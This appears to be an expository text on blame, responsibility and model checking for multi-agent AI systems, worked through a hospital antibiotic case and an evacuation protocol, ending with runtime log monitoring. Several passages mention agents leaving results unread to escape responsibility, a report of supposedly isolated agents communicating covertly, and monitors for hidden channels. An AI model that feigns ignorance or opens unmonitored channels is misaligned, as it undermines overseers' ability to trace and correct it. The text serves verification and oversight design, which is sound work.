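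A group can have an obligation that none of its members has. In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York. Reportedly, 38 neighbours saw or heard part of the attack, but 35 minutes passed before anyone called the police. The group was obliged to call because somebody does so in every best history, but the caller could be any of the neighbours, so no particular neighbour had that obligation. One woman stopped her husband from calling because she thought 30 people must have already called. Five agents that receive the same alert are in a similar position. The designer can name one agent to respond and a second to take over if the log shows no response within a minute.

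### Blame with and without knowledge

Obligations guide agents before they act. To judge agents afterwards, *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) uses the old principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. A coalition $C$ is blameworthy for an outcome $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ happened and $C$ had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. In one example, a man in California left his gun where a small child could fire it, and his two-year-old granddaughter was killed. He never wanted her to die, but he could have prevented her death by locking the gun away.

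This definition also blames people who could have prevented harm only by luck. In Naumov and Tao's *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), a truck with failed brakes approaches an intersection. The driver of a car can avoid it either by slowing down or by speeding up, depending on how fast the truck is going, which she can't tell. She slows down, and they collide. Speeding up would have saved her, but she had no way to know that. A self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would have no such excuse. The epistemic definition therefore requires know-how:

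$\mathrm{Blame}_C\,\varphi$ is true exactly when $\varphi$ happened and $C$ had a joint action that would have prevented $\varphi$ in every world $C$ could not rule out beforehand.

The coalition's knowledge here is its distributed knowledge. The agent that read the prescriptions and the agent that read the test results are therefore blameworthy as a pair for the dangerous discharge, though neither is blameworthy alone. Any larger coalition that contains them is blameworthy too, even if it also includes an agent that had nothing to do with the case, so a designer should look for the smallest blameworthy coalitions.

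Sometimes one agent knows how to prevent a harm but another has the power to do it. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) uses the case of Tatiana Tarasoff, whom Prosenjit Poddar killed in 1969 after telling a university psychiatrist that he intended to. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists who recognise such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may include a warning. In the paper's model, the danger peaks in either October or November, and Tarasoff's parents can take her away in one of those months. They have a strategy that would save her, but they don't know which month to choose, and the university does. The formula $\mathrm{Blame}_C^D\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ happened and coalition $C$ knew how coalition $D$ could have prevented it. Ordinary epistemic blame is the special case in which $C$ and $D$ are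 the same.

The formula doesn't represent whether $C$ gave a warning. It would still be true if the university had told the parents everything and they had ignored it. A designer who uses the formula has to check the log for a warning before finding anyone at fault.

### One patient and three agents

Suppose a patient needs an antibiotic tonight. If her kidneys are healthy, drug X will cure her and drug Y won't work. If they are failing, Y will cure her and X will poison her. Without a drug that works, the infection will do her serious harm. Only 10% of patients on her ward have failing kidneys, so the prescribing agent gives X unless it learns that hers are failing.

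In the morning the booking agent arranges for a nurse to give the drug, and the booking is final. The laboratory agent then receives a result showing that the patient's kidneys are failing. It knows the prescribing agent's rule, but it files the result without telling anyone. The prescribing agent chooses X, and the patient comes to serious harm. The definitions give these verdicts:

| Agent | Obligation | Could have prevented the harm | Knew how to prevent it | Knew how another agent could have |
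|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Tell the prescribing agent (not done) | no | no | yes |
| Prescribing | By default, give X (done) | yes | no | no |
| Booking | Book the nurse (done) | no | no | no |

The prescribing agent caused the harm by fulfilling its default obligation. In the terms of *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023), the agent objectively ought to have given Y, but given what it knew, it had no subjective duty to do so. It is causally responsible for the harm but not informationally responsible, because it didn't cause the harm knowingly.

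The laboratory agent counts as unable to prevent the harm because a strategy has to work whatever the other agents do, and the prescribing agent might have ignored its message. If the designer instead treats the prescribing agent's rule as a fixed part of the system, one message would have been enough. The laboratory agent then could have prevented the harm and knew how, so it is blameworthy in its own right. This reading makes more sense for software that reliably follows its rules.

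The verdicts also depend on how the designer describes the outcome. If the outcome is "the patient is poisoned", the epistemic definition blames the booking agent, because it knew that not booking a nurse would have prevented the poisoning. It does so even though the patient would then have gone untreated. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) deals with such cases by counting a coalition as blameworthy only if it could have prevented the outcome without sacrificing more than a set limit.

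### Dividing blame by degrees

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, measure blame on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare the probability of harm given what a group did, $p_1$, with the probability if it had coordinated on something better, $p_2$:

$$\text{blame} = (p_1-p_2)\cdot\frac{N-c}{N}$$

Here $c$ is the extra cost of the alternative, and $N$ determines how much cost counts as an excuse. A group's blame is the highest value that any feasible alternative gives, or 0 if none would have reduced the risk.

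They assign blame to groups first, because judging each agent alone can leave everyone almost blameless. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish whatever he does, so each is almost blameless when judged alone. As a group, they are very blameworthy if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but much less so if no two of them speak the same language.

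Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value from game theory to divide a group's blame among its members. A member's share is the amount by which the group's blame rises when that member joins, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time. A member can get some blame even for acting well. In one of their examples, a seven-member committee rejects a good bill. A member who voted for the bill has a blame of about 0.02 because she could have put pressure on the others, while a member with the same beliefs who voted against it has about 0.07.

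For the patient with the infection, let $N$ be 10, and suppose that sending a message costs 1 and waiting for one also costs 1. Judged by the prescribing agent's beliefs, which put the chance of failing kidneys at 10%, the alternatives look like this:

| Alternative | Risk of harm | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory agent sends the result, and the prescribing agent reads it in time in 80% of cases | 2% | 0.072 |
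| The prescribing agent asks, and the laboratory agent answers in time in 40% of cases | 6% | 0.036 |
| The laboratory agent sends the result and the prescribing agent waits for it | 0% | 0.080 |

The booking agent can't reduce the risk, so its share is 0. The laboratory agent adds 0.072 if it joins before the prescribing agent and 0.044 if it joins after, which averages to 0.058. The prescribing agent's share is 0.022. Under the epistemic definition, the prescribing agent had no blame, but here it gets more than a quarter of the blame because it could have asked.

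The result changes if we use the laboratory agent's beliefs instead. That agent was certain that X would do harm, and it believed the prescribing agent could have removed the whole risk by choosing Y, without any drawback. The prescribing agent's share of the blame is now 0.64, though it knew less than the laboratory agent, whose share is 0.36.

Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs to use, but in the committee example they judge each member by her own. Doing the same here gives shares of blame of 0.36 for the laboratory agent and 0.022 for the prescribing agent. These fit the earlier verdicts best, though they no longer add up to the blame of any one group. Since the probabilities and costs are also estimates, a designer can use such numbers to decide which handover to fix first, but should be reluctant to base penalties on them.

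### Agents that would rather not know

If ignorance removes duties, an agent can escape them by not reading its messages. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they may incur. Such an agent would have a motive to leave test results unopened if the epistemic definition determined its responsibility.

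The usual reply is that agents also have duties to find out. Pacuit and colleagues give the example of a hospital patient who has a heart attack. The hospital can't plead ignorance, because it is obliged to be aware of her condition at all times. But they leave this obligation out of their formal analysis, and their definition wouldn't produce it for the prescribing agent, because asking isn't part of every best history. If its patient's kidneys are healthy, the agent can give her X without asking and everything goes well. A designer can fix this by giving a low value to every history where the agent prescribes before reading the latest kidney result, even if the patient recovers. Reading it first is then part of every best history, and the agent knows this without knowing the result.

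Some ignorance is a better excuse than other ignorance. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) uses the philosopher Rik Peels's example of a father who gives his daughter chocolate that a stranger has poisoned. The father is blameless if he had no reason to suspect this, but he has only a partial excuse if he had heard that someone was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood and noticed that the bar had already been opened. In the paper's logic, an agent is excusably ignorant of a truth if that truth holds in none of the other worlds the agent considers, either because it is false there or because the question never comes up. The prescribing agent fails this test because it considered failing kidneys possible.

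The test is too lenient towards an overconfident agent, which may have ruled out the danger for no good reason. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a drunk driver who believes it is safe to drive. We still blame him, because we judge him by what he ought to have believed. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes a similar standard for companies. A company is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided an easy check that would almost certainly have given it the answer. This standard is simple to apply to AI agents if the log records which results were available to an agent and which it opened.

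### The people who deploy the agents

Blaming software may also suit the people who deployed it, since an AI agent can't pay damages or go to prison. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, warn of a "circle of blame" between the developers and owners of autonomous systems. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the opposite danger, the temptation to seek a human scapegoat, and argues that in a system of many agents the chain of responsibility may have no single end. It suggests people can still trace a failure to its source if they set out detailed promises about what each agent will do.

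Software can do part of the tracing. *BLADE* (2026) takes the log of a failed task, works out which earlier events each decision depended on, and checks how the agents used that information. It then estimates which agent was responsible and which step contained the decisive error, without using the correct answer. It doesn't identify a responsible person, so the designer also needs a record of who wrote and who approved each agent's instructions.

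The definitions of blame can also cover people if the designer includes them in the model. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) describes a dean who could decide a question alone but passes it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none is individually responsible. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have decided otherwise. By the same reasoning, a hospital that leaves its discharge decisions to a vote among AI agents would be responsible for whatever they decide.

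Naumov and Tao prove that this pattern holds for all yes-or-no decisions in which everyone can see the earlier moves. Some individual is always responsible exactly when, on every path the decision can take, one participant at some point can force either answer. This conflicts with the protections against faulty agents, which avoid giving any single agent that power. One compromise is to let the agents vote and give a person the final say. That person also needs enough information to use it, because when participants have incomplete information, Naumov and Tao count someone as responsible only if they knew how to get the other result. Someone who has to approve 500 plans a day without time to read them can reject any plan but doesn't know which ones to reject, so the blame belongs with whoever set that workload.

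In the antibiotic case, the person who set up the three agents knew nothing about this patient's kidneys. But she could have instructed the laboratory agent to send every kidney result to the prescribing agent, and the prescribing agent to wait for the result. Those instructions would have protected the patient whatever the result was. If she knew that the prescribing agent gave X by default and that nobody was sending it the results, she knew how to prevent the harm and has no excuse under the epistemic definition, although each of the three agents individually does.

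## Checking the design before and during use

The antibiotic case involves only two agents and one test result, so a person can check by hand that the two instructions would have protected the patient. With ten agents, messages that may get lost and a secret to keep, there are too many possible histories to check this way. In model checking, a program takes a description of the agents and their channels, plus a requirement written as a formula, and automatically tests whether the system meets the requirement in every state it can reach. If the system doesn't meet it, the program can usually produce a history that leads to the failure.

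### The evacuation, checked by hand

Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, describe a program that evaluates a formula from the inside out. To find the states where agent $i$ knows $p$, the program first finds every state where $p$ is false. It then marks each state that agent $i$ can't tell apart from one of these. The agent knows $p$ in the states that remain unmarked. For common knowledge, the program repeats the marking with the whole group's relations until a round marks nothing new.

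The evacuation model has 16 worlds. Write each as four letters, in the order river, dam, truck, fire, with Y if the private fact is true and N if it is false. The actual world is YYYY, but the designer can't know this in advance, so the protocol has to work in all 16. Let each agent announce whether its fact is true. Suppose also that West City is the right choice whenever the bridge is usable, East Town if only the tunnel is, and North Hill if neither is. After the announcements, this formula has to be true for every agent $i$ in every world:

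$$K_i\,\mathit{west} \lor K_i\,\mathit{east} \lor K_i\,\mathit{north}$$

The first step is to list the worlds and label each with the right choice:

| Right choice | Worlds | Number |
|---|---|---|
| West City | all that begin NN, NY or YN | 12 |
| East Town | YYNN, YYNY, YYYN | 3 |
| North Hill | YYYY | 1 |

The second step is to work out which worlds each agent can't tell apart. After four announcements, every agent has all four letters, so it can tell any two worlds apart. The third step is marking. "North Hill is right" is false in 15 worlds, but no agent confuses any of them with YYYY, so YYYY stays unmarked and every agent in that world knows that North Hill is right. The same reasoning applies to the other two choices, and the protocol passes in all 16 worlds.

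Now drop the announcement about the fire. Agents 1, 2 and 3 know only the first three letters, so the worlds fall into eight pairs that differ in the last letter. In seven pairs this makes no difference to the right choice. The exception is YYYY and YYYN. "North Hill is right" is false at YYYN, so the program marks YYYY for agents 1, 2 and 3. "East Town is right" is false at YYYY, so it marks YYYN. The formula therefore fails in both worlds, and the program can report this counterexample:

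- The world is YYYY, so both the bridge and the tunnel are unusable.
- Agents 1, 2 and 3 make their announcements, and agent 4 makes none.
- Agent 1 can't rule out YYYN, where the tunnel is open and East Town is the right choice.

Losing the announcement about the truck also causes failures in two worlds, while losing the one about the river or the dam causes failures in eight. Ordinary testing could easily fail to reveal that the fire announcement is missing. If a designer ran the faulty protocol from five worlds chosen at random, there would be a 51% chance that all five runs would go well.

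### What the tools take as input

This model becomes too large to work through by hand once each message can be lost separately. With 12 messages between the four agents, the 16 worlds become 65,536 combinations.

MCMAS, one of the best-known tools, takes a program that describes each agent separately. The designer lists each agent's variables and actions, which actions it may take in each local state, and the rules for updating its variables. In an example from Lomuscio and Penczek, a sender keeps transmitting a bit until it gets an acknowledgement and then does nothing. The requirements MCMAS checks can combine knowledge with time, as in "whenever the first train is in the tunnel, it knows that the second is not".

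MCK also takes code for the agents and their environment, but the designer marks which variables each agent can observe and chooses how much the agent remembers. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) uses a setting in which an agent can use only the current time and its current observation. This setting suits agents that have no memory between steps, as long as the observation includes everything in the prompt.

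Most such tools are built for reasoning about time, as *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (2023) points out, whereas SMCDEL is built for reasoning about announcements and other events that change what agents know. Its input has three parts, which *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) calls the vocabulary, the state law and the observables. For the box with two coins, the vocabulary could be "the penny shows heads", "the quarter shows heads" and "the coins match". The state law is that the third fact is true exactly when the first two have the same truth value, which leaves four possible combinations out of eight. The observables are the facts each agent observes, here one each for Alice, Bob and Charles. A public announcement adds its content to the state law.

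Researchers have checked some systems whose requirements are much like the hospital's. In the dining cryptographers protocol, three cryptographers learn after dinner that either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid. They want to find out whether it was the agency without exposing a colleague. Each neighbouring pair tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then says whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, but a cryptographer who paid says the opposite. An odd number of "different" answers means that a cryptographer paid. One requirement is that the other two then know that a colleague paid but not which one, and model checking confirms that the protocol meets it. A designer could write the rule for the patient on lithium in the same form, with one agent learning of a danger but not its cause.

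### How large a system can be

The tools handle large models by storing a set of states as a formula that is true in exactly those states, instead of listing them. The formula usually takes the form of a binary decision diagram, which is a compact flow chart of yes-or-no questions. For example, the bridge is unusable in four of the 16 worlds, and a diagram can identify those four with two questions, one about the river and one about the dam.

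Behnke and colleagues compare how hard the checking is with and without this compression:

| What the formula may contain | Model lists every state | Model is compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | fast | possibly very slow |
| Knowledge and public announcements | fast | possibly very slow |
| Knowledge and private messages or other events | possibly very slow | possibly very slow |

"Fast" means that the time grows polynomially with the size of the input, and "possibly very slow" means that the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for belief bases. Compression seems to make checking slower only because time is measured against the size of the input, and the compressed input is much shorter. The hospital model with 40 facts has about a trillion states, while SMCDEL's description of it may fit on a page. Behnke and colleagues therefore recommend writing the compressed description directly,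 without building the full model. According to Lomuscio and Penczek, requirements about what a coalition can achieve are considerably harder to check when agents see only part of the state. The hospital's requirements about know-how are of this kind.

A 2015 estimate put the practical limit for MCMAS at around $10^{12}$ reachable states, about the size of that hospital model. VerICS, a tool that translates the question into one large logical formula, handled between $10^6$ and $10^{50}$ states, but for the largest models it typically checked only 10 to 40 steps ahead. Such a search can find a violation, but finding none doesn't prove that longer histories are safe.

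The number of states is only a rough guide to how hard a model is to check, because many histories differ in ways that don't matter. If two agents each do something that doesn't affect the other, their order makes no difference to most requirements, and a program can check one order and skip the other. In a model of ten trains sharing a tunnel, this reduced more than 2,000 states to 39. It barely helped with the cryptographers when the formula had the same branching form.

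### Instructions that mention knowledge

A knowledge-based program can contain a line such as "Cancel the drug if you know that her kidneys are failing." No computer can run this line as written, because what an agent knows depends on what else could have happened. To implement it, someone has to replace the condition "you know that her kidneys are failing" with a test of the agent's own data that is true exactly when the agent knows this.

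In the muddy children puzzle, the knowledge-based program is "say yes if you know that you are muddy". A child can carry it out by counting the muddy foreheads she sees. If she sees *n*, she says yes in round *n* + 1, unless someone has said yes already. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) derives this behaviour automatically from the knowledge-based program.

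Such a replacement may not exist, or there may be several. Suppose two agents each have the instruction "act if you know that the other will act". They follow it if both always act, but also if neither ever acts, so the instruction doesn't determine which behavior the designer gets. Now give one agent the instruction "send the report if you know that you will never send it". If it never sends the report, it knows this and should send it, but if it does send it, the condition is false and it shouldn't, so no implementation can follow this instruction. MCK avoids both problems by allowing only conditions about the present. For agents that rely only on the time and their current observation, every program then has exactly one implementation, which MCK can compute.

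Alpturer and colleagues used the model checker MCK to look for unnecessary rounds in FloodSet, a textbook procedure for getting $n$ agents to choose the same value at the same moment, although up to $t$ of them may crash. In each round, every agent sends everyone all the values it has seen. In the textbook version, the agents choose the lowest value after $t+1$ rounds. For three agents, two of which may crash, MCK showed that they have the necessary common knowledge after two rounds instead of three. A proof then confirmed that $n-1$ rounds are enough whenever $t$ is at least $n-1$. If the agents also count their incoming messages, an agent that hears from nobody else can choose at once, since it must be the only one left.

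MCK could do this only for small groups, and the agents in these tests might crash or fail to send messages but never lied. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013) proves that knowledge-based programs can be exponentially shorter than ordinary plans but require more computing while they run, when an agent works out what it knows as it goes along. For language-model agents, the designer should replace the knowledge conditions with concrete checks in advance. An agent told to act "if you know" will probably act if it feels sure, in whatever sense a language model does, while software can check whether tonight's kidney result is in the agent's log.

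### Recovering when the facts change

A patient's kidneys may start to fail after every agent has correctly recorded that they are healthy. A requirement that agents know the facts therefore has to allow them some time to catch up. Alshammari and Bennis (2026), in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, published in January, define resilience in a logic of time and knowledge. If $q$ becomes true at some moment, the group $N$ is epistemically resilient if this formula is true at that moment:

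$$(\neg E_N\, q)\;\,\mathcal{U}_{[0,\alpha_1]}\;\,\mathcal{G}_{[0,\beta_1)}\,E_N\, q$$

In words, the agents do not all know $q$ until some moment at most $\alpha_1$ steps later, and then they all know it for at least $\beta_1$ steps. The time they take to learn it is called recovery, and the time their knowledge then lasts is called durability. A second formula sets similar limits, $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$, on how soon and for how long all the agents act optimally. A group would fail the first formula if it learned the new fact, briefly lost it and regained it, even if all this happened within the time allowed.

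The two measures trade off against each other. An agent that changes its mind after a few surprising observations recovers quickly but may soon have to change it back. Waiting for more evidence makes the agent more likely to be right but delays its recovery.

The case study used simulated learners, not language models. Twelve agents in a ring repeatedly chose among 16 actions with noisy rewards, and at step 1,400 of 2,500 the rewards changed. In the new method, an agent that finds its predictions failing repeatedly gathers evidence about what has changed and announces its conclusion, and the others revise their beliefs. The comparison methods gradually forget old rewards. Alshammari and Bennis then varied the size of the group:

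| Method | Steps to recover, 10 agents | Messages | Steps to recover, 300 agents | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn alone | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 | 0 |
| Share statistics at every step | 600 | 50,000 | 650 | 1,500,000 |
| Learn alone, announce changes | 400 | 20 | 950 | 54,000 |
| The same, but act before the announcement has reached everyone | 350 | 20 | 410 | 54,000 |
| Share statistics and announce changes | 160 | 50,010 | 150 | 1,581,000 |

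With ten agents, 20 well-chosen messages did more good than 50,000 routine ones. With 300, announcements had to travel up to 150 links around the ring, so agents lost a lot by waiting for them. The agents that learned alone may never have recovered, since only 1,100 steps remained after the change. The agents that announced changes also had the advantage of starting with a list of possible environments to choose from, but nobody has such a list for everything that can go wrong with a patient.

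Everything in the two formulas has a deadline, so a monitor can detect any violation within a fixed number of steps. Alshammari and Bennis give this number as the larger of $\alpha_1+\beta_1$ and $\alpha_2+\beta_2$. But elsewhere they count the time allowed for action from when the agents know the new fact, and on that reading a designer should replace the second sum with $\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\beta_2$. With the case study's limits (550, 600, 174 and 436 steps), detecting a violation could then take up to 1,160 steps. The simulation ended 1,100 steps after the change, too soon to show whether a group that recovered at the last permitted moment would also have met the durability requirement.

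### What a proof covers when the agents are language models

MCMAS requires a table of the actions an agent may take in each local state. Nobody can write such a table for a language model, because the model may respond to the same text in different ways, including ways nobody has thought of. A designer can guess how the model usually behaves and run MCMAS on that guess, but the resulting proof doesn't cover cases where the model behaves differently.

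Letting the agent in the model do anything that the surrounding software permits is safer. Suppose the booking software refuses to book a discharge until the laboratory, records and pharmacy agents have each made an entry for that patient. The checker can prove that no booking happens earlier, whatever the agents write. But it can't prove that the laboratory agent will ever report a dangerous result, and will return a history in which the agent never does. The designer then knows that the software has to take over this duty, which it could do by automatically copying each new result to the prescribing agent.

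Even then, "knows" in the proof means only that an agent has received enough information. A model checker would have found that all the HiddenBench agents knew the right choice once they had shared their facts, although a few still answered wrongly. Behnke and colleagues mention work that combines SMCDEL with language models to improve the language models' reasoning, but a language model still has to describe the situation to SMCDEL correctly.

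The model also makes assumptions about communication channels. *A process algebraic framework for multi-agent dynamic epistemic systems* (Aldini, 2024) presents a language for describing agents in which an agent can send a statement only if it knows the statement to be true, and only the recipient learns anything. A designer who uses this rule unchanged rules out lies, mistakes and eavesdropping before checking starts. Alshammari and Bennis assume that every message arrives within one step and leave unreliable communication for later work.

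Different errors about channels threaten different requirements. If a channel is less reliable than the model assumes, agents may fail to learn what the proof guarantees they will, as in the evacuation without the fourth announcement. If the model omits a channel, agents may learn what the proof guarantees they can't. For example, the prescribing agent might read about the lithium in a temporary file that both agents can open. METR (2026) found in August that agents assumed to be isolated from each other had been communicating, so any proof that relied on their isolation would have rested on a false assumption. A designer should therefore check knowledge requirements with some messages missing, and secrecy requirements with some extra channels added.

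### Watching the message log

Once the system is running, the designer can test the same requirements on its log. Suppose a new kidney result arrives at 10:00 and every agent must know it by 10:30. A monitoring program checks the log for a record that the result reached each agent's prompt by then. If the record for the booking agent is missing at 10:31, the requirement has failed, and the monitor can alert a nurse. The monitor can detect this failure only because the requirement has a deadline. If the requirement were that every agent will eventually know the result, it could never fail while the log was still growing, because the result might still arrive.

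An alert after an irreversible action is too late to prevent harm, so the monitor has to check such actions before they happen. The software should test the log when an agent asks to book the discharge, and hold the booking if an entry is missing. For reversible actions, a delay does more harm than it prevents, and an alert afterwards is usually enough.

Checking that a secret has been kept is harder than checking that a message was delivered. Searching for forbidden words would have missed the ibuprofen warning, so the monitor needs a small model of the relevant facts. Before each message reaches the prescribing agent, the monitor removes the worlds that the message would let the agent rule out. If the patient takes lithium in every remaining world, the monitor holds the message. With two facts, there are four worlds to check. The check is only as good as the model, since the agent may also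 have information that isn't in the log.

A monitor that reads only the official messages will miss unofficial channels, so it should also record which files and shared stores each agent opens and compare them with the channels in the epistemic model. Another test is to put a random code in one agent's private file and search for it in everything the other agents write. If it turns up, there is a channel that the model leaves out. Its absence proves little, because agents can pass on information without copying it.

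The designer should also update the model with what the monitor finds. If the designer assumed that every message arrives and the log shows that three in 10,000 did not, the old proof no longer applies. The designer has to add lost messages to the model and rerun the checker, which may well return a counterexample like the one in the evacuation, where three agents can't rule out the possibility that nobody can reach a town.
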